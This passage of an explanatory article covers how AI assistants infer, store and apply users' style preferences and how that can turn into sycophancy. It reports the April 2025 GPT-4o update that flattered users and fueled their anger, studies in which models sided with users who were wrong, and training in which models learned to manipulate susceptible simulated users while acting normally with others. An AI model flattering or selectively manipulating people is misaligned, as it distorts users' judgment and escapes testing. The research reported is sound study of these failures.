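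Session length is harder to interpret for an assistant than for a feed. People often open a feed with nothing particular to do, but they usually bring a task to an assistant, so a long session may mean the assistant is failing at it. Among the Google developers, conversations with a negative tone averaged about ten messages, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones, so length would have been a poor measure of satisfaction.

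Return visits are only slightly more informative. Nam and colleagues found that developers whose messages were more positive in one four-week period were more likely to use the assistant in the next, but the correlation was only 0.15. People may return to a tool they dislike because their employer provides it, or stop using one they like because the project has ended. Maya visits daily, but she could love the warmth, tolerate it or never have thought about it.

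When a user goes silent or leaves, the reason is also unclear. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a 2025 paper on learning from user conversations, reports positive feedback in only 1.25 percent of user messages and suggests that satisfied users often just end the conversation. But dissatisfied users leave too. One participant in *Feedback by Design*, a 2026 paper on why people give chatbots so little useful feedback, described abandoning a task if it wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes. Another stopped correcting a chatbot once it had got basic things wrong more than twice.

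### Complaints and rephrased requests

In a conversation, unlike a feed, users can object in their own words. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 public conversations with chatbots and found feedback in 77 of them. There were 101 instances:

| What the user did | Instances |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased a request | 37 |
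| Asked for clarification | 24 |
| Said what was wrong and how to fix it | 18 |
| Said only that something was wrong | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the chatbot | 9 |

Users have a practical reason to complain but not to thank the chatbot, since a complaint may get them a better answer. Complaints also become more common as a conversation goes on. Liu and colleagues labeled every message after the first in 34 everyday conversations and found feedback in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onward.

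Some rephrased requests are clearly about style, such as "Shorter, please." But a user may also rephrase a request because the assistant got a fact wrong or misread her question, or because she has changed her mind. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for labels on a chart's axis, which is a request for missing content.

Finding this feedback automatically adds errors. In the 2024 study, a language model flagged 134 passages as feedback in the hand-labeled conversations, but only 58 matched the human reader's labels. It missed 43 of the 101 instances the reader had labeled. Some of its mistakes were debatable, such as treating "Can I make you on my own computer?" as a request for clarification.

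Nam and colleagues instead used a model to classify the emotional tone of developers' messages. They found a positive or negative tone in about 8 percent of messages, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. The model's labels matched human ones in 75 percent of a sample. But it often labeled pasted error messages as angry, so the researchers had to separate these from the developers' own writing. All these detection models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

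Liu and colleagues found that many of the requests that led to praise in the Chatbot Arena conversations were attempts to jailbreak the model, or get it to break its safety rules. Users praised the model to encourage it to go further. A company that trained on well-received answers without filtering them would reward some responses to these attempts.

### Whether complaints are useful for training

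Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints could improve a model for everyone. They took requests that had led to complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either using the complaint or starting from scratch. They trained two small models on each set. On a benchmark of 80 short questions, training on the answers that used the complaints produced better models in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, it produced worse models in all four. In the worst case, the score was 31.8 with the complaints and 51.7 without them.

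One explanation the researchers offer is that users state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, while training on complaints may teach a model to look for unspoken wishes instead of following instructions. If so, training a model to pick up hints about style might also make it worse at following a plain request for brevity.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who wrote the 2024 study, replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026). They argue that the complaints are useful but that automatic graders fail to recognize this. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem 89 percent of the time with the complaint and 70 percent without it. For the smaller model, the figures were 53 and 26 percent.

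They then had another model compare the two revisions without showing it the complaint. When the larger model had fixed the problem only with the complaint in hand, the grader preferred the fixed answer just 34 percent of the time. This could be a serious difficulty for style, because a grader that isn't told a user wanted a shorter answer has no basis for preferring the shorter one.

The percentages from real conversations are uncertain because the automatic check on whether a problem had been fixed agreed poorly with human annotators. It agreed well on answers where the researchers had deliberately inserted errors, and complaints helped there too. The two groups also tested different things. A complaint can be very useful for fixing the answer it refers to and still be poor training data for a model that serves everyone.

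The second paper also suggests why. Before running the test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to select the complaints that should apply to every user who asked the same question, and it selected only 47.9 percent. As an example of a complaint that doesn't apply to everyone, they describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Such remarks are noise in population-level training, but they could help a system adapt to one person. The system would still have to determine whether they apply beyond the current request, since the user might be vegan or might be cooking for a vegan guest.

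### The user's own manner of writing

Each message is a sample of the user's writing, so an assistant can respond to her style from the first exchange. A user who writes formally might want a formal reply, and one who writes tersely might want a short one. But she might also be terse because she is typing on a phone, writing in a second language or used to search engines. Nam and colleagues cite a theory from the 1990s that people unconsciously apply social rules to computers. If they do, a courteous message may show only that the user has good manners.

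*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) evaluates methods that infer a description of someone's writing preferences from text she has written. A language model judged how closely each description matched the preferences that actually guided her writing. This is a sensible test for an assistant that drafts text in her voice, but it doesn't show how she wants to be answered. A user who writes long, careful sentences for a novel might prefer comments on them as a list. A user's tone is an especially poor guide to how candid a response should be, because people who write warmly don't necessarily want gentle criticism.

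### Learning from edits

When a user edits an assistant's draft before using it, the changes show which words she removed and what she replaced them with. She makes these edits because she needs the text, whereas a thumbs rating is extra work for the company's benefit.

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built a framework called PRELUDE for learning from them. It measures the user's effort by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If *y* is the assistant's text, *y′* is the user's version and *Δ* is the edit distance between them, the aim is to keep the total over *T* documents as low as possible:

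*Δ(y₁, y₁′) + Δ(y₂, y₂′) + … + Δ(yₜ, yₜ′), where t = T*

CIPHER records a user's preferences as readable text. When the user substantially edits a draft, a language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain the edit, such as "bullet points, brief", and the system stores it with a record of the document. For a new document, the system finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their descriptions and adds the result to the model's instructions. If the user barely changes the draft, the system stores the description it used for that draft.

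The best versions of CIPHER reduced total editing by 31 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails, compared with no learning. Two simpler methods, which inferred a single preference for all documents, increased the editing of summaries by 20 and 35 percent. They did badly because the user in the experiment wanted different styles for different documents, including playful stories for news articles and bullet points for encyclopedia entries. A system that learned one style for Maya from all her conversations could make a similar mistake.

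But this user was GPT-4, following preferences that the researchers had written. In a small check, three people left 60 percent of CIPHER's summaries unedited, compared with 76.7 percent when the system had been told the preference. They were also applying assigned preferences instead of their own.

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found that real people were harder to learn from than simulated users. They tested simplified methods of this kind with GPT-4o as the user and then with 30 people, who revised summaries for a children's television program or for busy managers. The methods improved after a single edit from the simulated users, but with people, one method did not improve significantly. The other did, but its participants seemed tired and mostly just cut sentences, so the researchers concluded that neither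 method had provided a reliable benefit.

The experiment is weak evidence against CIPHER, because it left out the step of looking up similar documents. It was also small, and Gröner and Chiou excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished it, mostly for rushing or for leaving the first summary unchanged. The experiment does show how little some edits reveal. One system correctly recorded that a user had shortened a summary a lot, but not the lengths, so its later summaries were no shorter. People also tend to accept a draft that is good enough, so they may leave in plenty that they would never have written.

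Participants in the same experiment scored each summary from 0 to 100 before revising it, so their ratings can be compared directly with their edits. Higher scores went with less editing, but the correlation was only −0.32. Some people evidently disliked a summary but edited it little, or liked one and changed it anyway. An edit shows more clearly than a rating which feature the user objected to, especially if she changes the tone and leaves the facts alone. But an untouched draft is about as hard to interpret as an unrated reply, since she may have been satisfied or in a hurry.

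Edits are also evidence mainly about text the user plans to use. Maya revises her own chapters after reading the assistant's comments, but she has no reason to revise the comments. If she asked for a letter to a literary agent and then deleted its compliments, the assistant would learn how she likes to address agents, but she might still want compliments from the assistant.

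## Storing an inferred style and applying it later

An assistant loses what it infers from an edit or a complaint when the conversation ends, unless the system saves it. To use the inference later, the system has to extract a candidate preference from the user's behavior, decide whether it is lasting, store it with its context, retrieve it when relevant, apply it to the answer, and revise it when the user changes their mind. If each of these six steps worked 90 percent of the time and the failures were independent, all six would succeed only 53 percent of the time.

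### From a remark to a stored note

Suppose a user reading a recipe on her phone tells the assistant "shorter, please". The system might infer that she prefers short answers. That already goes further than her request, which was about one recipe.

One way to identify lasting preferences is to have a model classify them. *EpiPersona* (2026) instructs a model to separate stable preferences, which are long-term and consistent, from dynamic ones, which depend on the situation. Another way is to wait for repetition. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) inferred candidate preferences from more than a million social media actions, checked them against repeated evidence and dropped the weak ones. This would remove the claim about short answers if the user never asked for one again. It wouldn't help with Maya, whose thumbs-ups are frequent but ambiguous.

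Many systems store preferences as text. POPI, a method from Chen et al. (2025), uses one model to condense past choices, conversations and other signals into a short plain-language summary, then gives that summary to a second model along with the user's request. People can read such a summary, unlike a list of numerical weights.

Summaries have to stay short, however. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, trained a small model to read a user's history in chunks and rewrite its memory after each one:

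*Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁)*

Here *f* is the model, *Cᵢ* is the latest chunk and *Mᵢ₋₁* is the memory so far. The memory can hold about 2,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the model must select what to keep before the user makes the next request. If it drops something, later updates can't recover it, because they use only the old memory and the new chunk. For example, the memory might keep "prefers short answers" through several rewrites but lose "for recipes, on her phone".

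A system can give the model the whole memory with every request or retrieve only the entries most similar to it. The model then has to decide how much a stored preference should affect the answer. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) offers models three options: ignore the preference, let it support the answer, or let it dominate. A preference for short answers should probably support most answers and dominate very few. If the user asks for a full explanation of her tax bill, the assistant should ignore that preference.

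### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes three generations of ChatGPT's memory. The first, saved memories, dates from April 2024. ChatGPT wrote notes during a conversation, and OpenAI says the feature relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a July trip to Singapore. Anything ChatGPT didn't write down was lost, and the notes went out of date.

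In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that selects information to remember from past chats. At first it supplemented ChatGPT's saved notes, but the June 2026 version is meant to work without them. That version went first to paying users in the United States. It produces a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. The process also updates old entries, changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

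OpenAI tested how well each generation of the system recalled facts, followed preferences and stayed current. The Decoder reports that the score for preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent. It doesn't date the lower figure, but this is presumably the 2024 system's score, since the scores for facts start in that year.

These numbers may have little to do with response style. OpenAI's definition of a preference covers instructions about how to respond ("don't bring up Stan again"), personal constraints ("I'm vegetarian") and facts that affect what is relevant, such as living near San Francisco. Only the first kind could include style, and the example given for it is about a topic. In the test OpenAI describes, a vegetarian asks for meal ideas and ChatGPT should suggest vegetarian ones. A system could do very well at this and still misjudge how much criticism a novelist wants. OpenAI doesn't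 describe testing whether ChatGPT ignores a preference when it doesn't apply.

### Who starts the storing

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined what ChatGPT had saved about real people. Eighty regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, used their legal right to obtain their data and donated it. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 users. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory". Only 84 entries, or 4 percent, followed such a request, so ChatGPT appears to have saved the other 96 percent without being asked.

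*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found almost the same thing with different users. It classified 95.36 percent of 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan as automatic, using a search that covered several languages and allowed for typing errors. Both studies cover saved notes from before the June 2026 system. They suggest that even the notes, which OpenAI describes as relying on strong cues, rarely needed an instruction to remember.

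A keyword search can miss some requests. "From now on, keep your answers brief" is an instruction about the future, but it contains none of the words that Dash and colleagues list, so the search could count an explicit choice of style as something ChatGPT saved without being asked. Loosening the search causes the opposite mistake. When Zaman and Hoque tried it, their program began classifying questions like "do you remember the news?" as commands.

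The studies measured who initiated storage, not whether users knew about it. ChatGPT sometimes displays a notice when it updates its memory, so a user who never asked for an entry may have seen the notice and been happy with the entry. But when Zaman and Hoque tried this themselves, the notice didn't appear every time.

Dash and colleagues also found that 84 percent of ChatGPT's entries were directly grounded in what the user had said. But an entry can match the conversation and still be wrong about the person. In one of Zaman and Hoque's examples, whose details they altered for privacy, temporary symptoms became a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". Similarly, if a user asks for gentle answers during a bad week, a note that she prefers gentleness would be grounded in what she said but might be wrong by the following week.

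### How accurately models infer preferences

To measure accuracy, researchers need to know what users actually prefer, so they often invent the users. Jiang and colleagues generated conversations for 1,000 fictional people with more than 20,000 preferences, most of them only implied. For example, someone might ask for help with an email that mentions a favorite restaurant. Models then answered a new question, either in their own words or by choosing among four reasonable replies, only one of which suited that user. Versions of GPT-5 got 40 to 55 percent right, while guessing among the four replies would get 25 percent.

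The length of the history didn't seem to be the main problem. Removing irrelevant conversations cut it from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 but didn't significantly improve accuracy. The small model with the 2,000-token memory did better than GPT-5, scoring 55.2 percent on the multiple-choice questions and 60.7 percent on the open ones. But it had been trained on thousands of similar questions, so it might lose some of this advantage with real people.

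Models did worst when they had to distinguish the user's preferences from somebody else's, with an accuracy of only 17.5 percent. This would be a constant risk for Maya, whose chapters are full of other people. If her heroine can't bear criticism, a poorly designed system might save that as a fact about Maya.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a model extract lasting claims about people from real, public chatbot conversations and from three synthetic datasets with invented users. Annotators checked whether the conversations supported the claims, and found problems with an additional 22 percent of the claims when the conversations were real.

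The researchers had GPT-5.4 sort the claims that annotators were unsure about. Just over half were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French. Another 16 percent mistook details of a task for facts about the user. For example, when one user asked for a fictional cover letter, the model recorded that the user had five years of marketing experience.

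Many of these errors were easy to fix. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgments and sent the claims it flagged back to the original model for revision. In a test on 250 claims, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58 percent to over 90 percent. The classifier caught about 93 percent of the bad claims, but about 40 percent of the claims it flagged were fine. These false alarms matter less than they would if the system deleted flagged claims, because the model can keep a good claim or soften it.

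### Inferring style from the way people write

Few of these preferences concern style, which is harder to test because nobody can look up whether a reply was warm enough. A model that grades the replies may also reward good writing rather than personalization. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata showed this by telling a model to act as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about them. The grader rated the result more than twice as personalized as an ordinary reply.

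Their benchmark, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, gets around the problem by making users' tastes arbitrary. Each simulated user has traits that show in how she writes, such as enthusiasm, and a random table links these traits to the style she wants:

*p = C a*

In this formula, *a* lists her traits, *C* is the table and *p* is the resulting list of preferences. Enthusiastic users may want persuasive answers in one run and the opposite in the next. Each link between a trait and a preference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the grader's own tastes cancel out on average, and an assistant that ignores the user scores zero. An assistant can't raise its score by assuming that cheerful people want cheerful replies, so it has to learn the links from the reactions of 4,000 other users.

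The most successful method, called routing, trains a classifier to predict from a new user's messages which aspect of style she cares about most. The system then adds an instruction such as "be persuasive" to the model's prompt. On Qwen-3.5-27B, routed answers beat unpersonalized ones in 64 percent of the cases that weren't ties. Finding similar users and summarizing their tastes gave a much smaller gain and worked only with the larger of two models. A third method, which turned the user's messages into numbers that steered the model, made no significant difference.

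These results probably overstate how well the methods would work for real users. The researchers designed APM so that the way a person writes determines what she wants to read. The benchmark shows that some methods can find such a link, but it doesn't test whether the link exists in real people.

### Retrieving a preference and acting on it

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the later steps with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers based four simulated users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, changing the names so that models couldn't recognize them. Each user had 14 preferences, such as tone, length and when the assistant should ask permission, with separate settings for work and personal life. Over 99 sessions covering four months, the users never stated these settings but reacted to what the assistant did. The researchers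 then checked whether the assistant chose the right setting for each preference.

Models with no memory were right 49.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 45.2 percent for random choice. Three systems that searched a store of past conversations did no better than models with no memory. A simpler system, which kept one file of notes and gave the model the whole file every time, reached 59.2 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to these averages, at about 58 percent with the file and 47 percent with no memory, so a newer model hadn't solved the problem.

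The searches seem to have failed because they matched on the wrong kind of similarity. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant, and all the systems had stored the objection. When the assistant next had to decide whether to contact her unprompted, one search returned the old reminder but not the objection, and the other two returned unrelated details of past tasks. In a larger sample, the three search systems supplied a relevant preference in 7 of 334 cases, while the file did so in 60 of 111.

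Similarity search worked for CIPHER, the system that learned from edits, because its user's preferences depended on the kind of document. But a user may complain about tone while discussing any topic.

Even when the researchers told the models the right setting, the models nearly always selected it but didn't always follow it. For five settings, including terse answers and hidden reasoning, replies followed the selected setting only 60 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the rest. In one case, a model selected the setting for hidden reasoning, then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. A user who gets a long answer after asking for a short one can't tell whether the assistant lost her preference or still had it and failed to apply it.

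Models may also apply too much of what they remember. Zhang and colleagues showed people and models a request together with facts about a user, and asked which facts should affect the answer. Each person picked about 20 percent of the facts, while the models picked 40 to 60 percent. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. When the researchers gave models only the facts that most people had considered relevant, annotators still judged 54.6 percent of the personalized answers no better than generic ones. On average, the personalized answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than generic answers, and those from some open models did worse. However, the annotators were judging on behalf of strangers, and the users themselves might have valued the personalization more or found it creepier.

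*OP-Bench* (2026) measures this over-personalization, the use of remembered information where it is irrelevant or makes the answer worse. It covers irrelevant remarks, repetition and sycophancy. In tests of 30 combinations of models and memory systems, adding memory lowered scores by 26.2 to 61.1 percent, and models gave more than twice as much attention to the memories as to the user's question. Existing methods of filtering the output helped only a little and often made useful personalization worse. The conversations were synthetic, so the size of the drop may differ in real use.

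### Misplaced, outdated and stereotyped preferences

Li and colleagues give an example of a preference carried into the wrong context. A user asked the assistant to handle one task at a time in a personal session, but wanted it to organize several topics together at work. The memory file recorded the first request as a general rule and a later correction at work as a narrow exception, so three of the four models kept handling work tasks one at a time. Although the file improved accuracy overall, when preferences differed between the two settings, models with the file got both right only 14.4 percent of the time, compared with 21.8 percent with no memory.

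The file did help when preferences changed, but models using it still chose correctly both before and after a change only 25.4 percent of the time, against 11.2 percent without memory. OpenAI's example of a stale memory is a user who has come home from Singapore, asks for takeout and gets a list of restaurants in Singapore. Stale style preferences are harder to catch. A trip has an end date, so a system can work out that it is over, but a student who asked for very simple explanations in her first week of statistics may never say that she has outgrown them, even if she finds the assistant a bit dull.

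The third error is guessing a user's preferred style from a group she belongs to. If a user mentions that she is 74, an assistant might start explaining computers slowly and without technical terms, even though she could be a retired programmer. Jiang and colleagues found signs of this across many kinds of preference. Models were right 48.9 percent of the time when a user's preference fitted a stereotype, 41.6 percent when it was neutral and 33.0 percent when it went against one. The models were apparently relying on stereotypes even though they had access to the user's own conversations.

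A stereotype can raise average accuracy, since some stereotypes are true of most people in the group. But people who don't fit the stereotype have to keep correcting an assistant that seems to work well for everyone else.

### What to record about Maya

A system that summarized Maya's history might store "Prefers warm, encouraging feedback." The sentence gives no hint of where it came from. She might have said it, or a model might have guessed it from a few thumbs. A more careful entry would look something like this:

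| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Preference | May like warm comments |
| Scope | Comments on drafts of her novel |
| Dates | First seen in March 2026, last seen in May 2026 |
| Evidence | Thumbs-up on 10 of 100 warm replies; no blunt replies shown |
| Source | Inferred; she has never been asked |

The scope would stop the assistant from using the preference when Maya asks whether a publishing contract is fair. The dates matter because a writer's needs change between a first draft and a final one. If she mentions in October that she is about to send the book to an agent, the assistant can check the five-month-old entry before relying on it.

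The evidence field would probably help most. An engineer, or a model checking the entry, could see that Maya has never had a blunt reply to compare with the warm ones, and decide to ask her. The source field shows which entry should take priority when two conflict. An instruction from Maya, such as "be harsh with this chapter", or a style she picks from a menu should override a guess.

None of the experiments above tested entries like this one, but they suggest two ways it could fail. A model that rewrites the whole memory every few conversations may drop the labels. The file in Li and colleagues' experiment seems to have blurred the line between work and personal life in a similar way. It would be safer to keep the fields in a separate record that the model can add to but can't paraphrase. The system may also fail to retrieve the entry. If Maya shares a chapter about a shipwreck, a search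 for similar text will bring up earlier conversations about ships. The system should instead load her feedback preferences whenever she shares a draft, whatever its subject.

One drawback of recording evidence is that the company keeps more information about her. It could limit this by storing counts and dates instead of passages from her novel.

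## How a learned style turns into flattery

Suppose the record of Maya's preferences is accurate, and she enjoys warm comments on her drafts. An assistant that uses the record may criticize her chapters more kindly, or it may criticize them less. Criticizing less would be sycophancy, which means flattery or agreement that the facts or the quality of the user's work do not warrant. A system can be right about what a user enjoys and still become sycophantic, because many people enjoy praise they haven't earned.

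### Flattering everyone and flattering one user

Training a model on many people's ratings can teach it to flatter everyone, if people rate flattering answers higher. Adapting to one user leaves the model unchanged, but her profile or past conversations can make it shift its answers toward what she seems to believe or want to hear.

A company has to know which of these is happening before it can fix the problem. Deleting Maya's profile won't help if the model flatters everyone, and a new model may not help if it relies just as heavily on her profile.

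Each mechanism is a chain of causes, and the evidence for some steps is much better than for others:

| Mechanism | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Population-level training | People rate flattering answers higher | Experiments and records of human choices, with mixed results |
| Population-level training | Training on those ratings makes the model flatter people more | Partial; no test here isolates real users' thumbs ratings |
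| Population-level training | The company releases the model because trial users like it | Happened at OpenAI in April 2025 |
| Individual adaptation | The system records that a user likes agreeable answers | Systems save inferences unasked, but how often they save this one is unknown |
| Individual adaptation | The record makes the model agree when it shouldn't | Tested on 14 models with invented users |
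| Individual adaptation | The user rewards the agreeable answers, which strengthens the record | Plausible but untested |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version's responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

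During reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, OpenAI uses several reward signals to score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

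A new signal can change which answer wins without becoming the largest part of the score. Suppose a candid answer gets 8 points from the primary signal and 5 from the thumbs signal, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If the thumbs signal has 20 percent of the weight, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

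OpenAI's usual tests gave little warning. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. An A/B test compares two versions on different users, and this one relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. If training on thumbs ratings had made the model please people at the expense of candor, it would have scored well on a test that measured whether people were pleased.

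Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Its pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy either. OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. By Sunday, 27 April, it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

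OpenAI said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and it called its explanation of how the changes had combined an early assessment. It had released several changes at once, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial in separate tests. The account doesn't report results from removing only the thumbs signal, so readers can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal.

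OpenAI had seen cases in which the model's stored memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory broadly increased it. The GPT-4o case is therefore reasonable evidence that population-level training can produce flattery, but weak evidence about the effects of adapting to individual users.

### Whether people reward flattery

Researchers had suspected human ratings of encouraging flattery before this happened. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants. They also found, in a large public set of human choices between answers, that people tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs. When they optimized Claude 2 more strongly to score well on a model of human preferences, some kinds of sycophancy increased.

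In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to sycophantic advice about personal conflicts. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

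They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person in one of these dilemmas and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot for eight rounds. Those who used the approving chatbot rated its answers about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than the others rated theirs. They also trusted it more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher.

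The approving chatbot left people more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends. Its users gave it better ratings, so a company that had only the ratings would have chosen it, even though the researchers thought it was distorting users' judgment.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no balanced reply in between. The researchers had considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, one live chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The second chatbot must have condemned some participants unfairly, so participants may have preferred the approving one partly because they disliked unfairness.

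In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged replies that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Critical replies seemed the least warm. Perceived warmth generally peaked at replies that supported the user but still offered balance and analysis, and more flattery didn't raise it. For conflicts in personal relationships, however, warmth rose again with the most flattering replies. A company that wants its assistant to seem warm may therefore gain little from flattery on most subjects. But a user might still give a thumbs-up to the reply that flatters her most, even if she doesn't find it warmer.

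A model trained on ratings may also learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), trained models on feedback from simulated users. Some models learned to recognize users who were susceptible to manipulation and manipulate them, while behaving normally with others. The two mechanisms can therefore overlap, because training that is the same for everyone can produce a model that singles people out without a stored profile. Such a model may behave normally with typical users, so a test on them could miss the manipulation.

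### A common measure for three explanations

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares human preferences, grading by language models, and personalization as explanations for sycophancy. It uses the same basic measure for all three, so the results are easier to compare than those of separate studies. The researchers work at Meta, which makes its own assistants.

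The measure is inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a user's claim, preference or view of themselves when the situation calls for correction or qualification. Agreeing with a true statement doesn't count, though it might under a cruder test. To apply the measure, a language model first needs a label for the user's claim, such as valid, false, unsupported or contested. It then classifies the reply as one of seven types, from a strong challenge to explicit validation.

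A reply can be sycophantic without explicitly agreeing with the user. In one example, a user who has read that vaccines cause autism asks how this works, and the reply says the picture is complex and still debated. The researchers classify this reply as sycophantic because it treats a settled question as open, even though it sounds balanced. The automatic grader's judgments matched those of human annotators on about 92 percent of 299 examples and 93 percent of another 99.

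The researchers also built SycoDrift, a test set of 3,298 messages, each written to push a model toward agreeing with a particular invented user. The users come from PersonaMem-v2, Jiang and colleagues' memory test. The messages vary in subject, in stakes and in how open the user seems to disagreement.

### What human choices favored

For the first explanation, Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. HH-RLHF, the set Sharma and colleagues had used, comes from paid workers who imagined they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena has its visitors' votes, and Community Alignment has choices by people in five countries. The researchers checked how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did:

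| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

People favored agreement only modestly, and in every dataset the most common result was a tie. The gaps were also often large where agreement was warranted, such as about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena when the user had made a valid factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they like agreement.

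The more detailed results are less reassuring. Invalid moral claims least deserve agreement, yet they produced the largest reported gap for any kind of claim, 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena. The gap for these claims was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. When more was at stake, the preference for agreement was stronger in Chatbot Arena but weaker in HH-RLHF. So a company can't assume that its raters punish flattery without checking its own data.

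Training on agreement could cause problems even when the agreement is warranted. If most users' claims in a dataset are true, the better answers will usually agree with them, and a model may learn to agree with claims without checking whether they are true. The researchers raised this possibility but didn't test it, because they examined the choices without training a model on them.

All three datasets contain choices between answers. Flattery may do better in thumbs ratings, because a user who sees only one reply can't compare it with another.

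### When a language model does the grading

Companies also use language models to grade answers during training, usually against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a rubric for a good quality, such as supportiveness, could reward agreement by accident. They had Claude Opus write the rubrics and didn't mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that validated users' views. The social harmony rubric favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

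They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same request, and the grader scores each one. If *rᵢ* is an answer's score, *μ* is the average for the group and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, the answer's advantage is approximately

*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) ÷ σ*

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes four comments on Maya's chapter, and the grader gives them 8, 6, 6 and 4. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the top comment's advantage is (8 − 6) / 1.41, or 1.41. If the scores were 6.2, 6, 6 and 5.8, its advantage would still be 1.41, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. A grader that scores encouraging comments only slightly higher can therefore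 push the model strongly toward them, if it does so consistently.

For each of 20 qualities, the researchers trained one model with a rubric that emphasized the quality and another with a rubric that suppressed it. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasize a quality agreed inappropriately in 39.88 percent of cases, compared with 36.93 percent for the models trained to suppress one. The gap grew from 0.34 points after ten steps to 2.95 points at the end, when it was positive for all 20 qualities. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

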